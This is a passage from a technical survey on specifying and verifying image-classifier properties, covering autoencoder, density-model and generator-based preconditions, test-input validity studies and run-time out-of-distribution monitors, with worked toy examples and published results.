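The autoencoder excludes the static but copies the white frame perfectly, although it never trained on one. The classifier labels this frame "truck", so the frame remains a counterexample to the claim that anything labelled "truck" has wheels, and it would remain one even if ε were reduced to 0.

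Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this happens with every fully trained linear autoencoder. Such a network has no ReLU, and training leads it to keep the d directions in which the data vary most. If the columns of a matrix V are these directions and the data average is zero, the copy of an image x, written as a row of numbers, is xVVᵀ. Now take any list c of d numbers and build the input a = cVᵀ. Its copy is

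aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The error is zero however large the numbers in c are, so an input can be as far from the training data as one likes and still have a perfect copy.

Autoencoders with ReLU can have the same problem. Bouman and Heskes give the example of two-dimensional data on the diagonal, where both coordinates are equal. An autoencoder with one ReLU can copy these points, but it also copies points on the diagonal far beyond the data. They observed similar behaviour when they trained small ReLU autoencoders on artificial datasets.

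Pixel values have limits, so points at arbitrary distances aren't valid images, but a white frame is. Whether a particular image autoencoder copies that frame accurately depends on the network's training and size, and an analyst can check by running the frame through it.

The length of the latent vector affects how well an autoencoder can exclude noise. *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022) compares 19 autoencoders trained on MNIST, using test data that include several kinds of noise. When the latent vector was short, the networks turned the noise into something resembling a digit, which makes the reconstruction error large. When it was long enough, they produced another out-of-distribution image instead. A short latent vector therefore makes it easier to exclude noise, but it also blurs real digits and can push them over the error limit.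 The autoencoders of Xie and colleagues had 10 hidden units and had to match every pixel to within 0.14 or less. Xie and colleagues don't say what share of real test images met this condition.

An additional condition on the latent vector can exclude some easily copied inputs. In the toy example, the white frame has latent numbers (1, 1), while the second number is at most 0.2 for every truck. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) combine the reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance from the average latent vector, and report that this often improves detection. This distance measures each direction relative to how much the training data vary in it. Bouman and Heskes are more sceptical, because their experiments include anomalies whose latent vectors lie close to those of normal data.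 The Mahalanobis distance also involves squares, which a solver for linear constraints can't handle directly. Limiting each latent number to a range is a linear constraint, but it has the weaknesses of boxes described earlier.

A rule that explicitly excludes white frames can still admit similar ill-formed images. An analyst could require a difference of at least 0.3 between the brightest and darkest pixels. In the toy example, the verifier could then return (1, 1, 0.6, 0.6). The autoencoder copies it perfectly and the classifier labels it "truck", although its bottom row is too bright for a truck.

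### Density models and plain images

Another kind of specification network is a *density model*, which learns to assign high probability density to its training images. The precondition requires an image's density to be above some limit. Researchers usually report density in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means the image is more likely under the model.

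Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow. Glow is a *flow*, a network that converts an image into a latent vector of equal length and can reverse the conversion exactly. The density of an image x is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where f is the conversion, p_z is a standard Gaussian (a bell curve in every dimension), and the last term accounts for how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x.

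| Input | Model trained on Fashion-MNIST | Model trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images from the training dataset | 2.958 | 3.464 |
| Images from another dataset | 1.833 (MNIST digits) | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Frame of a single colour | 0.339 (black) | 0.589 (mid-grey) |
| Random pixels | 8.686 | 15.773 |

The models correctly assign static a very low density, but they assign a blank grey frame a far higher density than the pictures they trained on. The gap between the grey frame and an average CIFAR-10 test image is 2.875 bits per value. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap adds up to 8,832 bits, which makes the grey frame's density 2⁸⁸³² times higher. Any lower limit on density that excludes this frame would also exclude almost every real image.

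The pattern for house numbers also appeared in a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which represents an image by a distribution over latent vectors, and in PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one at a time. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain part of this with an approximation for a version of Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image. If two datasets have the same average image, the difference between their average log densities is roughly

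(1 / 2σ²) · Σ α_c² (v_c − u_c), summed over the three colour channels c.

Here v_c is the total pixel variance of the training data in channel c, and u_c is the variance of the other dataset. The numbers α_c depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. The variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the house numbers. CIFAR-10 has the higher variance in every channel, so the formula predicts a higher density for the house numbers whatever the weights are. By the same reasoning, a frame in the average colour should have an even higher density, since it doesn't vary.

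This explanation doesn't settle the case of a white frame, whose brightness is far from the average. Nalisnick and colleagues tested black frames on Fashion-MNIST, where black is the background colour, and mid-grey frames on CIFAR-10. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence by comparing a whole set of single-colour images with CIFAR-10 images. In random pairs with one image from each set, Glow assigned the single-colour image the lower likelihood in only 2.4% of cases, and PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, did so in 0.6%. A useful detector would approach 100%, as both models did on random noise.

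Serrà and colleagues attribute the failure to visual complexity. They divided images of random noise into square blocks and replaced each block with its average. As the blocks grew from one pixel to the full image, the likelihood rose steadily. Across all their datasets, images that an ordinary compressor such as PNG could shrink to smaller files also tended to have higher likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations between compressed file size and likelihood were stronger than −0.9.

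### High density and typical samples

The point with the highest density can be unlike anything that a distribution produces. Consider a standard Gaussian with 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. At distance r from the centre, its density is

p(z) = (2π)⁻³⁹² · exp(−r²/2),

which is highest at the centre. But r² is the sum of 784 squared numbers, each of which is 1 on average. It therefore averages 784, with a standard deviation of about 40, so r is usually close to √784 = 28. More than 99% of samples lie between 26 and 30 from the centre.

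The density at the centre is e³⁹², or about 10¹⁷⁰, times the density at radius 28. Hardly any samples fall there because there is so little space near the centre. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows with r⁷⁸³, so the probability of finding a sample at that radius is proportional to

r⁷⁸³ · exp(−r²/2).

The most likely distance of a sample from the centre is √783, or about 27.98. The probability that a sample falls within 14 of the centre is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁸. A precondition that requires a point to have at least the density found at radius 30 includes almost every sample, but it also includes the centre.

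*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes testing whether the likelihood is typical for the training data, so that it can be too high as well as too low. The test identified the out-of-distribution data in several cases where a plain density limit fails. Serrà and colleagues point out that the test needs a batch of inputs of the same kind, whereas a verifier examines one input at a time.

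An analyst could still set an upper and a lower limit for single images. With the CIFAR-10 model above, limits around 3.464 would exclude the grey frame at 0.589 and the static at 15.773, but not every image that shows nothing. As static fades into a grey frame, its density changes continuously from one value to the other, so at some point it matches the density of an average photograph. A verifier can search for such a point.

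Serrà and colleagues instead correct for complexity. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where both terms are in bits per dimension and L(x) is the size of the compressed image. A high score indicates an out-of-distribution input. A blank frame gets few bits from the density model but even fewer from the compressor, so its score comes out higher than that of a real photograph. With this correction, both models separated single-colour images from CIFAR-10 perfectly. The correction helped much less with other photographs. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar pictures of other objects, PixelCNN++ ranked the pair correctly in only 53.5% of cases, barely better than chance.

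The fault also appears in newer models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that input complexity strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and proposes another complexity correction. Such corrections can work as checks on individual images, but they are harder to use in a formal precondition because a file compressor isn't a piecewise-linear network and a solver such as Marabou can't encode it directly.

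### Invalid inputs in software testing

Software testers have studied the same question with many more images. A *test generator* alters existing images or creates new ones to find inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If an image shows nothing recognizable, the classifier's error on it isn't evidence of a fault that matters.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined three test generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on four MNIST classifiers and four house-number classifiers. They used a VAE trained on the same images as the classifiers to decide which tests were valid. They set its threshold to separate the training dataset from an unrelated one, which for digits was a dataset of clothing images. On average, the VAE classified 42% of the generated tests as invalid. The rate depended heavily on the type of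 change. For MNIST, it was over 90% when DeepXplore covered part of the image with a patch, but under 1% when it altered small squares. All of DeepConcolic's tests were invalid by this measure.

Invalid tests also inflate *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above a set level. Testers use coverage to judge how thoroughly they have tested a network. One MNIST classifier had 52 units, and the first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 of them, a coverage of 0.692. Adding the first 100 invalid tests raised the count to 42, a coverage of 0.808. In a quarter of the comparisons across classifiers, generators and coverage measures, invalid tests increased coverage by more than 10%. A tester who aims for high coverage may therefore collect meaningless images.

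Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's search, so that it looked for tests that were both valid and misclassified. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. But they used the same VAE to guide the search and to decide which tests were valid, so these figures don't show that a person would accept the images as valid.

The share of tests rejected depends heavily on the choice of validator. For three of the MNIST classifiers, the VAE rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's tests, and for the fourth it rejected under 1%. A validator based on PixelCNN++ rejected every test for all four classifiers. Both validators distinguished digits from clothing almost perfectly.

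### Agreement with human judges

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people, recruited through an online platform, to judge whether generated images were valid. They ran five generators on MNIST digits and house numbers, producing 100 images per generator for each dataset, and four of the five on ImageNet photographs, producing 20 images per generator. Two people judged each image, either choosing a label or answering that it showed nothing from the task. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two disagreed about validity.

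Riccio and Tonella compared people's judgements of the images with those of two automatic validators based on VAEs: DAIV, by Dola and colleagues, and SelfOracle. SelfOracle uses only the training data and rejects an image if its reconstruction error is unusually high. On average, the validators agreed with people on 78% of the images, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match.

That average hides how rarely the validators caught the invalid images. Adding up the published counts across generators gives:

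| Dataset | Images people accepted | Also accepted by DAIV / SelfOracle | Images people rejected | Also rejected by DAIV / SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 459 | 321 / 399 | 19 | 0 / 0 |
| House numbers | 296 | 218 / 249 | 70 | 40 / 29 |
| ImageNet | 64 | 64 / 64 | 6 | 0 / 0 |

Of the 95 images that people judged invalid, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of the images they correctly rejected came from DeepJanus, a generator whose house numbers were black and white. The validators rejected nearly all of its house numbers, including 46 that people could read. For the other generators combined, DAIV rejected 10 of the 65 invalid images and SelfOracle rejected none. A validator that accepted everything would have agreed with people on about 90% of the images, because most of them were valid.

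In the most striking case, people accepted 75 of DeepXplore's digits and rejected 18. DAIV accepted only 10 of those 75 and SelfOracle only 15, but both accepted all 18 that people had rejected. Riccio and Tonella attribute the wrong rejections to faint noise in the background, which people ignore but which spoils the reconstruction because every MNIST image has a completely black background. They also mention that DeepXplore's brightness changes turned some images almost entirely white or black, but they don't say whether the 18 were among them.

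Whenever the people in this study agreed about a DLFuzz digit, they accepted it. In an earlier experiment by Dola and colleagues, the PixelCNN++ validator rejected every DLFuzz digit. The two studies generated their images separately, but the contrast suggests that part of the reported 42% is slightly noisy images that people could still read.

On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including incoherent patchworks of objects. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to the variety of the training photographs, from which a VAE learns enough textures and edges to rebuild almost any image. They also set SelfOracle to reject only 0.01% of normal images, which explains part of the result. A stricter limit would catch more invalid images but also reject more valid ones. The limit ε in an autoencoder precondition involves the same trade-off.

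Riccio and Tonella recommend training future validators on slightly noisy images and including information about meaning, possibly collected from people. Even a perfect validity check would not determine which label is correct. Among the generated house-number images that people accepted as valid, only 38% on average still showed the original digit. An autoencoder precondition has the same limitation, so a claim about a particular object also needs a detector for that object.

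## Preconditions that let a generative model supply the inputs

An autoencoder or a density model judges images that the solver proposes. A *generator* can produce the images instead. It is a network G that turns a latent vector z into an image resembling its training data. The analyst feeds the output of G into the classifier f and asks the verifier whether

for all z in Z: Q(f(G(z))),

where Z is a set of latent vectors and Q is the postcondition. The verifier searches for a z instead of an array of pixels, so it can only return images that G can make. The precondition P is therefore the set of images G(z) with z in Z, and it excludes static as long as no z in Z produces static.

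Together, G and f form one ordinary network, so any verifier that supports their layers can analyse it. The latent vector is often much shorter than the list of pixels, so there are fewer numbers to search over, but G adds its own units to the problem, as a specification network does. A generator used this way is also called a *distribution model*, as in the title of a 2021 paper by Toledo, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, *Distribution models for falsification and verification of DNNs*.

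### A generator that comes with the right label

A generator trained only on trucks also solves the problem of writing "the image shows a truck" in terms of pixels. The claim that every truck gets the label "truck" becomes

for all z in Z: f(G_truck(z)) = "truck".

In the 2 by 2 world, the decoder of the autoencoder described earlier can serve as G_truck. It turns two numbers into the image (z₁, z₁, z₂, z₂). The truck score is then 4z₁ − z₂, the cat score is z₂ and the ship score is 2z₂. If Z limits z₁ to between 0.5 and 1 and z₂ to between 0 and 0.2, the truck score is at least 1.8 and the others are at most 0.4, so the property holds. If both numbers can range from 0 to 1, the verifier can return z = (0.5, 1), which gives the earlier spurious counterexample of grey pixels above white ones. Whether the property holds therefore depends on Z as well as on the generator.

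### Global correctness and global robustness

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, used one generator per digit to define what it means for a classifier to be right about digits in general. They call a classifier *globally correct* if, for every class c,

Pr[f(G_c(z)) = c] ≥ 1 − η,

where z is a random latent vector from a standard Gaussian and η is the accepted failure rate. This is a probabilistic property, so checking it takes no solver. They draw latent vectors, generate the images and count the correct labels. By their estimate, 10,000 samples give the probability to within about one percentage point.

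Their generators were *generative adversarial networks* (GANs). A GAN's generator is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. They trained one set of GANs on the standard MNIST digits and another on an augmented set that also contained rotated, sheared and shifted copies. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

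| Classifier | Standard GAN | Augmented GAN | MNIST test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training | 98.89 | 92.82 | 99.79 |
| Medium, standard training | 99.15 | 93.16 | 99.76 |
| Large, standard training | 99.38 | 93.80 | 99.80 |
| Small, augmented training | 97.84 | 95.20 | 99.90 |
| Medium, augmented training | 99.11 | 96.53 | 99.86 |
| Large, augmented training | 99.25 | 97.66 | 99.84 |
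| Trained against adversarial changes | 98.87 | 93.17 | 99.60 |
| Trained by defensive distillation | 99.64 | 94.78 | 99.17 |

All eight classifiers scored above 99% on the test set, so it barely separates them. On the augmented GAN, their scores ranged from 92.82% to 97.66%. The generator may have caused some of the errors by producing bad digits, so Fijalkow and Gupta asked five people to judge 100 generated digits. Four were either rubbish or misidentified. Fijalkow and Gupta conclude that a classifier needs a score of about 96% to match human perception.

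Every classifier exceeded 96% on the standard GAN. If the 100 digits were typical of that GAN, the classifiers must have given some unreadable images the label of the digit the generator was supposed to produce. Under the property, this counts as a success, although no label is correct for such an image. But the sample is small, and four generator failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%.

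*Global robustness* adds small changes to the latent vector:

Pr[f(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ within ε of z] ≥ 1 − η.

A small change to the latent vector z usually produces a similar image, perhaps with a slightly different slant or stroke. Each sampled z needs its own proof. Fijalkow and Gupta estimated that each proof would take between dozens of seconds and a few minutes on a medium-sized network, and they would have needed tens of thousands of proofs. At a minute each, 10,000 proofs would take about a week. They looked for violations instead, starting from a random "8" and moving its latent vector in 16 small steps towards a higher score for "3". This found misclassified digits in under a minute. Since the generator was trained only on eights, the method treats every image along the way as an 8, even if a person would read the last one as a 3.

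### A generator with known probabilities

A verifier can prove a property for every z in Z, but an analyst who uses a GAN has no simple way to choose a Z that produces the common images and leaves out the odd ones. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) presents a generator designed to give the set of all images above a given probability density a simple description in terms of z. The generator is a flow, like Glow, so each image has exactly one latent vector and its density can be computed exactly.

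They build the flow mainly from *additive coupling* layers. Such a layer splits its input into two parts, a and b, leaves a unchanged and shifts b by an amount that depends only on a:

(a, b) → (a, b + m(a)).

Here m is a small ReLU network. Suppose a and b are single numbers and m(a) = 2·ReLU(a). The input (1, −0.5) becomes (1, 1.5), and subtracting m(1) = 2 from the second number recovers the input. The layer is reversible even though m isn't. Other layers swap or mix the parts so that every number eventually changes.

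An additive coupling layer also preserves volume, much as pushing a deck of cards sideways changes its shape without changing its volume. The flow's other layers stretch or shrink space by the same factor everywhere. This means that the determinant in the density formula given earlier for Glow is a constant, so

log p(x) = log p_B(z) + constant,

where p_B is the *base distribution*, from which the latent vectors come. The densest images therefore have the densest latent vectors. A Gaussian base would make this latent set an ordinary round ball, whose description involves squares. Abu Zaid and colleagues prefer distributions such as the Laplace, for which

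log p_B(z) = −(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|) + constant.

The set of images above a density limit is now the set of all G(z) with |z₁| + … + |zₙ| ≤ r. These values of z form an L1 ball, which has flat sides, so a solver for linear constraints can represent it exactly. The analyst can calculate the radius r that contains any desired share of the model's probability.

### Noise before, digits after

To test this, Abu Zaid and colleagues shrank the MNIST digits to 10 by 10 pixels and trained one flow per digit, with three coupling layers of 100 units each. Their classifiers were about 90% accurate. The property required the classifier's confidence to exceed a set level whenever it output a certain digit. They defined confidence as Xie and colleagues did and set this level at 17 for the digits 7 and 8.

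The verifier Marabou found counterexamples in every run. It returned noise when any grey image was allowed, and images that look like a 7 and an 8 when the input had to come from a dense region of the flow. The researchers based this comparison on a few images they judged by eye, and they say that autoencoders give similar pictures. They claim that the flow's advantage is control over how much of the distribution the precondition covers. Some confidence levels between 1 and 15 also led to less typical digits from the same region.

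That region holds only 1% of the flow's probability. Abu Zaid and colleagues describe its contents as the top 1% most typical images. A counterexample from the region is still a fault in the classifier if the image is a readable digit, but a proof over the region would not cover the other 99% of images that the flow generates.

The paper doesn't state which base the verification runs used, but a standard Laplace base with 100 dimensions, one for each pixel, illustrates the geometry. The sum |z₁| + … + |z₁₀₀| has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The ball that holds 1% of the probability has a radius of about 78, so a typical sample lies well outside it. The ball that holds 99% has a radius of about 125, only 1.6 times as large. In 100 dimensions, though, its volume is more than 10²⁰ times as large, and the verifier has to search all of it.

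Even the small ball contains latent vectors that random sampling would almost never produce. One of its corners is (78, 0, 0, …, 0). In a random sample, the largest of the 100 numbers averages only about 5 in size, and the chance that any of them reaches 78 is about 10⁻³², so the flow has had practically no training near that corner. Abu Zaid and colleagues observed the consequence in their experiments, where solvers tended to pick extreme points that often produced out-of-distribution images, even when the region was supposed to hold the most typical 1%.

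They reduced the problem with a base distribution that keeps samples closer to the origin. The logarithm of a sample's L1 distance from the origin is normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The ball that holds 1% of the probability has a radius of about 0.85, while the largest coordinate of a typical sample is about 0.14. A corner's distance from the origin is therefore about six times that value. This is down from 15 times for the Laplace base, but the corners are still not typical.

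The 1% figure also applies to the model, not to real digits. When Abu Zaid and colleagues converted real digits into latent vectors, the vectors' distances from the origin didn't match the predicted distances at the low end, where the 1% region lies. The share of real digits in that region could therefore be quite different.

### What the VeriFlow proofs cover

Abu Zaid and colleagues also proved that the classifier labels every image from part of the 1% region of the "0" flow as a zero. They compared Marabou with ERAN, a tool that uses abstract interpretation. Both finished within seconds for classifiers with up to 15 layers, although Marabou was up to 70 times slower. Enlarging the set of latent vectors widened the gap, and Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a set that ERAN handled in 20 milliseconds. However, ERAN can't produce a counterexample when a property fails.

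The proofs cover only part of the region because ERAN needs a zonotope as its starting set, and the L1 ball isn't one. With a standard Laplace base, for example, a cube that just fits inside the ball lets each latent number vary between −0.78 and 0.78, and a random latent vector falls inside the cube with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Other zonotopes may contain more of the probability, but short run times on such sets are weak evidence of how long it would take to cover most of what the flow can generate.

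### Generators with meaningful controls

The latent numbers in a GAN or a flow usually have no meaning for a person. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, trained a generator whose two inputs are physical quantities. One is the distance d from a car to a lane marker, and the other is the angle θ of the car relative to it. The network under test receives the image and estimates the distance, so the correct answer is one of the generator's inputs. The property is

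for all (d, θ) in Z: |f(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres.

They collected 10,000 images from a driving simulator and reduced them to 16 by 16 pixels in black and white. They divided a range of distances and angles into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.01 radians, and ran a solver on every cell. The solver proved the property for 218 cells (55%), found counterexamples in 56 (14%) and gave no answer for 126 (32%). The run took 208 hours, with up to five cells in progress at a time.

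Each counterexample is a specific distance and angle, which an engineer can set up in the simulator to obtain a proper image. The failures cluster close to the marker at negative angles and about three metres away at positive angles, which suggests where to collect more training images.

Two numbers can't describe everything in a road scene. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added gaps of varying width to the lane marker and let the generator learn a third input to represent them. They allowed an error of 0.5 metres and redesigned the distance network, because the original couldn't handle the new images. Over a different range of positions, the solver verified 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

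*Probabilistic programs* let an expert build in more structure. They generate an image through a series of random choices, each of which can depend on earlier ones. Li and colleagues used an existing program for handwritten characters, which produces human-like examples in 50 classes. They argue that such programs mostly produce meaningful inputs and can avoid the boundaries where the true label changes, because an expert decides how the parts of a character relate.

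They then estimated how often small random changes to the pixels alter a classifier's label. For 95.0% of the generated characters, fewer than one change in 100,000 did so. The figure fell to 86.4% for a limit of one in 10¹⁰ and to 73.5% for one in 10¹⁵. Ordinary sampling with the same order of computing time found no violations at the two stricter limits. They analyzed only 60 of the 800 characters in detail and used a regression to predict the results for the rest, so these percentages are statistical estimates, not proven values.

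### Verifying without the decoder

More realistic images usually need a larger generator, which makes verification harder. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, measured this on a classifier that labels portraits by gender. (An LVM is a latent variable model, such as a GAN, flow or VAE.) They encoded two portraits that differ in head direction and checked whether the label stays the same for images generated from the latent vectors between the two encodings.

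An alternative method leaves the decoder out of the proof and uses it only to draw counterexamples. The method splits the classifier into early layers, which turn an image into features, and later layers, which turn those features into a label. It then trains a reversible layer that converts the features into a latent vector, together with a decoder that draws images from latent vectors. To check a set Z of latent vectors, the verifier runs the reversible layer backwards on Z and passes the resulting features through the later layers.

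| Method, for 100 queries | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder joined to the classifier | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Larger decoder | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| Decoder based on ResNet18 | 0 | 42 | 58 |
| Reversible layer, 32 latent numbers | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversible layer, 192 latent numbers | 88 | 12 | 0 |

The decoder based on ResNet18 produced the most realistic portraits of the three by a standard measure of image quality, but the verifier could not reach an answer in 58 cases with it. The reversible layer avoided this problem. With 32 latent numbers, its proofs took 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.8 seconds for the small decoder.

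The number of proofs rose from 61 to between 88 and 99, although the classifier and the queries stayed the same. Each method uses different intermediate cases between two portraits, so each proves a different property. A claim that a classifier is robust to head movements is therefore incomplete unless it names the generator or encoder that defines those movements.

A weakness of the reversible layer is that its counterexamples are latent vectors, and the decoded images may lack the features that caused the failure. Only 34% of the counterexamples for portraits still fooled the full classifier after decoding, compared with 85% for traffic signs and 70% for clothing. A short search starting from the images that no longer fooled it raised these shares to 100% for portraits, 92% for traffic signs and 96% for clothing. The portrait figures come from few cases because most portrait queries ended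 in a proof.

Hanspal and Lomuscio also acknowledge that the network under test helps define its own test, because its early layers determine where each image falls in the latent space. They reply that those layers, together with the reversible layer, amount to an ordinary encoder, and that two images with the same features must get the same label. This is correct, but if the early layers encode a portrait incorrectly, its features may fall outside the chosen set, and the proof would then not cover it. Preconditions based on activation patterns carry the same risk of circularity.

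### Real cases that the generator leaves out

Suppose the toy classifier is modified to subtract 20 times the brightness difference between the top two pixels from its truck score. The generator above always makes those pixels equal, so the subtraction has no effect on its images and the proof still holds. But the unevenly lit truck (1, 0.7, 0, 0) gets a truck score of −2.6 and a cat score of 0.3, so the network labels it "cat". No choice of Z would reveal this fault, because no latent vector produces the image.

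Hanspal and Lomuscio warn of the same effect in real decoders. If a decoder can't draw some variation, such as different kinds of glasses, the verifier's results may wrongly suggest that the classifier is unaffected by it. Fijalkow and Gupta's scores show how large the effect can be. Their small classifier with standard training scored 98.89% on digits from the standard GAN but 92.82% on digits from the one that had also learned from rotated, sheared and shifted digits. An analyst with only the standard GAN would have missed most of those failures. Part of the difference could come from digits that the augmented GAN drew badly, but the large classifier with augmented training still scored 97.66% on digits from the same GAN.

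Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two GANs on separate halves of a larger collection, with about 17,000 images of each digit in each half. Every classifier got roughly the same score with either GAN, so the results don't depend much on which half a GAN was trained on. But both halves came from the same collection and both GANs were trained by the same procedure, so both would lack any style of writing missing from the collection and anything that this kind of training tends to drop.

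A generator with a short latent vector leaves out almost every real image in a strict sense. With two latent numbers and 256 pixels, as in the lane-marker experiment, the generated images form a thin two-dimensional surface in a 256-dimensional space. A camera image with a little sensor noise will almost never lie exactly on it. An analyst can thicken the surface by extending the property to every image within a small distance ε per pixel of a generated one:

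for all z in Z and all x: if |xᵢ − G(z)ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then Q(f(x)).

This adds only linear constraints, but the verifier must again search over every pixel. The change also lets the analyst test coverage by searching, for each of a set of new real images, for a z in Z that brings G(z) within ε of the image. If the search succeeds for all of 459 independently drawn images, the analyst can be 99% confident, by the sampling formula given earlier, that fewer than 1% of images from the same source lie outside the precondition. A better search might succeed where this one fails, so the test can underestimate coverage but not overestimate it.

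A reversible flow can generate any image, since every pixel array has a latent vector. The analysis therefore omits an image only if its latent vector lies outside Z, the region of latent space the analyst chooses, and Z must be large to include unusual but valid images.

### Ill-formed images inside the latent set

Enlarging Z to include more real cases can let in images that show nothing. Four bad digits in 100 random samples may be tolerable for a statistical score, but one bad latent vector is enough for a verifier to return a spurious counterexample. Inspecting random samples is therefore a poor way to check Z. Abu Zaid and colleagues also drew images from the places where solvers tend to search, including the corners of the L1 ball. In 100 dimensions the ball has only 200 corners, so an analyst could inspect them all before running the verifier. This would find the worst cases at the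 corners but might miss those along the edges between them.

Some in-between images are hard to avoid because a ReLU generator is continuous, meaning that the image changes gradually as z changes. If a single generator makes both trucks and cats, and Z is connected, then every path through Z from a truck to a cat includes points where the generator outputs an image that is neither. Using a separate generator for each class removes these paths. But a class may also contain distinct kinds of object with nothing real between them, and its generator will still output unrealistic images between those kinds.

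The experiments on portraits and traffic signs limit the problem by staying close to known images. Hanspal and Lomuscio take a short line between two encoded images, vary one latent number trained to represent a specific change, or let all latent numbers vary a little. Proofs were much harder in the last case. With 32 latent numbers, they could verify a radius of at most 0.01, and could do so for fewer than 10% of the queries. To check whether a line contains the intended images, they render an object at intermediate angles and measure how far the encodings lie from the line. Training the encoder and decoder to be closer to exact inverses reduced these distances but didn't noticeably change the verification results.

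Some results suggest that newer generators rarely leave the set of meaningful images. In *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?*, Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025) studied diffusion models and related generators, which turn noise into an image over many steps. They proved that, under mild assumptions, very small errors in the learned steps change the density only where real data already have some. In an example with data on two crescents, even large errors moved samples along the crescents rather than off them. Such a generator would produce some kinds of image too often and others too rarely, but few meaningless ones.

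This result concerns random samples, whereas a verifier can use a starting point that random sampling would almost never produce. The result also doesn't rule out omissions. If a generator makes tankers too rarely, they may fall outside a region that contains only its highest-density images. Verifying a diffusion model joined to a classifier would also take a lot of computation, because the verifier would have to analyze every step of the generator.

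### Whether an approximate specification is good enough

One reply to these objections is that engineers in other fields also work with approximate specifications, and their calculations aren't dismissed because the models are inexact. A bridge designer calculates with assumed loads, and a proof about a flight controller uses simplified equations for the aircraft's motion.

Hanspal and Lomuscio defend latent sets on narrower grounds. They accept that such a set isn't guaranteed to be complete, but recommend it for changes that are hard to define mathematically, such as a new viewpoint or a partly hidden object. They also point out that a proof covers every image in the set, which tests on samples from the same generator can't do.

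The comparison with bridges is weaker because a bridge designer usually knows roughly how wrong the assumed load could be and can add a safety margin in the same units, while a generator's errors have no such common unit. Serrano and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.823 between their generated and original images, on a scale where 1 means identical, but that score doesn't measure how much the distance estimate could change between a generated image and the real one. Their distance network and generator also learned from the same 10,000 images, so a gap in that collection would affect both.

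These weaknesses matter less when an engineer compares two versions of the same network. Serrano and colleagues suggest rerunning the proofs after each update to check that the new version still works where the old one did. The generator is the same in both runs, so if a cell that had a proof now has a counterexample, the change must come from the network. The engineer can recreate the counterexample's distance and angle in the simulator and see whether the new version also fails on the original image.

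## Inputs outside the precondition: how often they occur and how they are caught

A proof that assumes a precondition P does not cover inputs outside P, but a deployed network processes those inputs like any others. The danger they pose depends on how often they occur and whether the rest of the system detects them.

### A bound on the remaining failures

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network satisfies the postcondition on every input in P. Let q be the share of inputs outside P among all the inputs that arrive in use. For a random one of these inputs, x,

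Pr[violation] = Pr[violation and x in P] + Pr[violation and x not in P] ≤ 0 + q.

The proof makes the first term zero, and the second can't exceed q, so the failure rate is at most q. The earlier stop-sign argument, with a detector that misses 5% of the signs, is an example of this bound.

If a camera delivers 30 frames a second and 1% of them fall outside P, then 1,080 of the 108,000 frames it produces each hour have no guarantee. The network may handle most of these correctly, but only testing can establish that.

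A *run-time monitor* checks each input during use and raises an alarm if the input seems to lie outside P. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of the frames outside P and raises a false alarm on 1% of the frames inside P.

| Frames per hour | Outside P | Inside P |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,080 | 106,920 |
| Monitor raises an alarm | 1,026 | 1,069 |
| Monitor lets the frame through | 54 | 105,851 |

The system now acts on only 54 frames an hour that have no guarantee. In general, if the monitor misses a share m of the inputs outside P, the rate of unflagged failures is at most q × m, which here is 0.05%. But the monitor also raises 2,095 alarms an hour, or one every 1.7 seconds on average, and about half of them are false.

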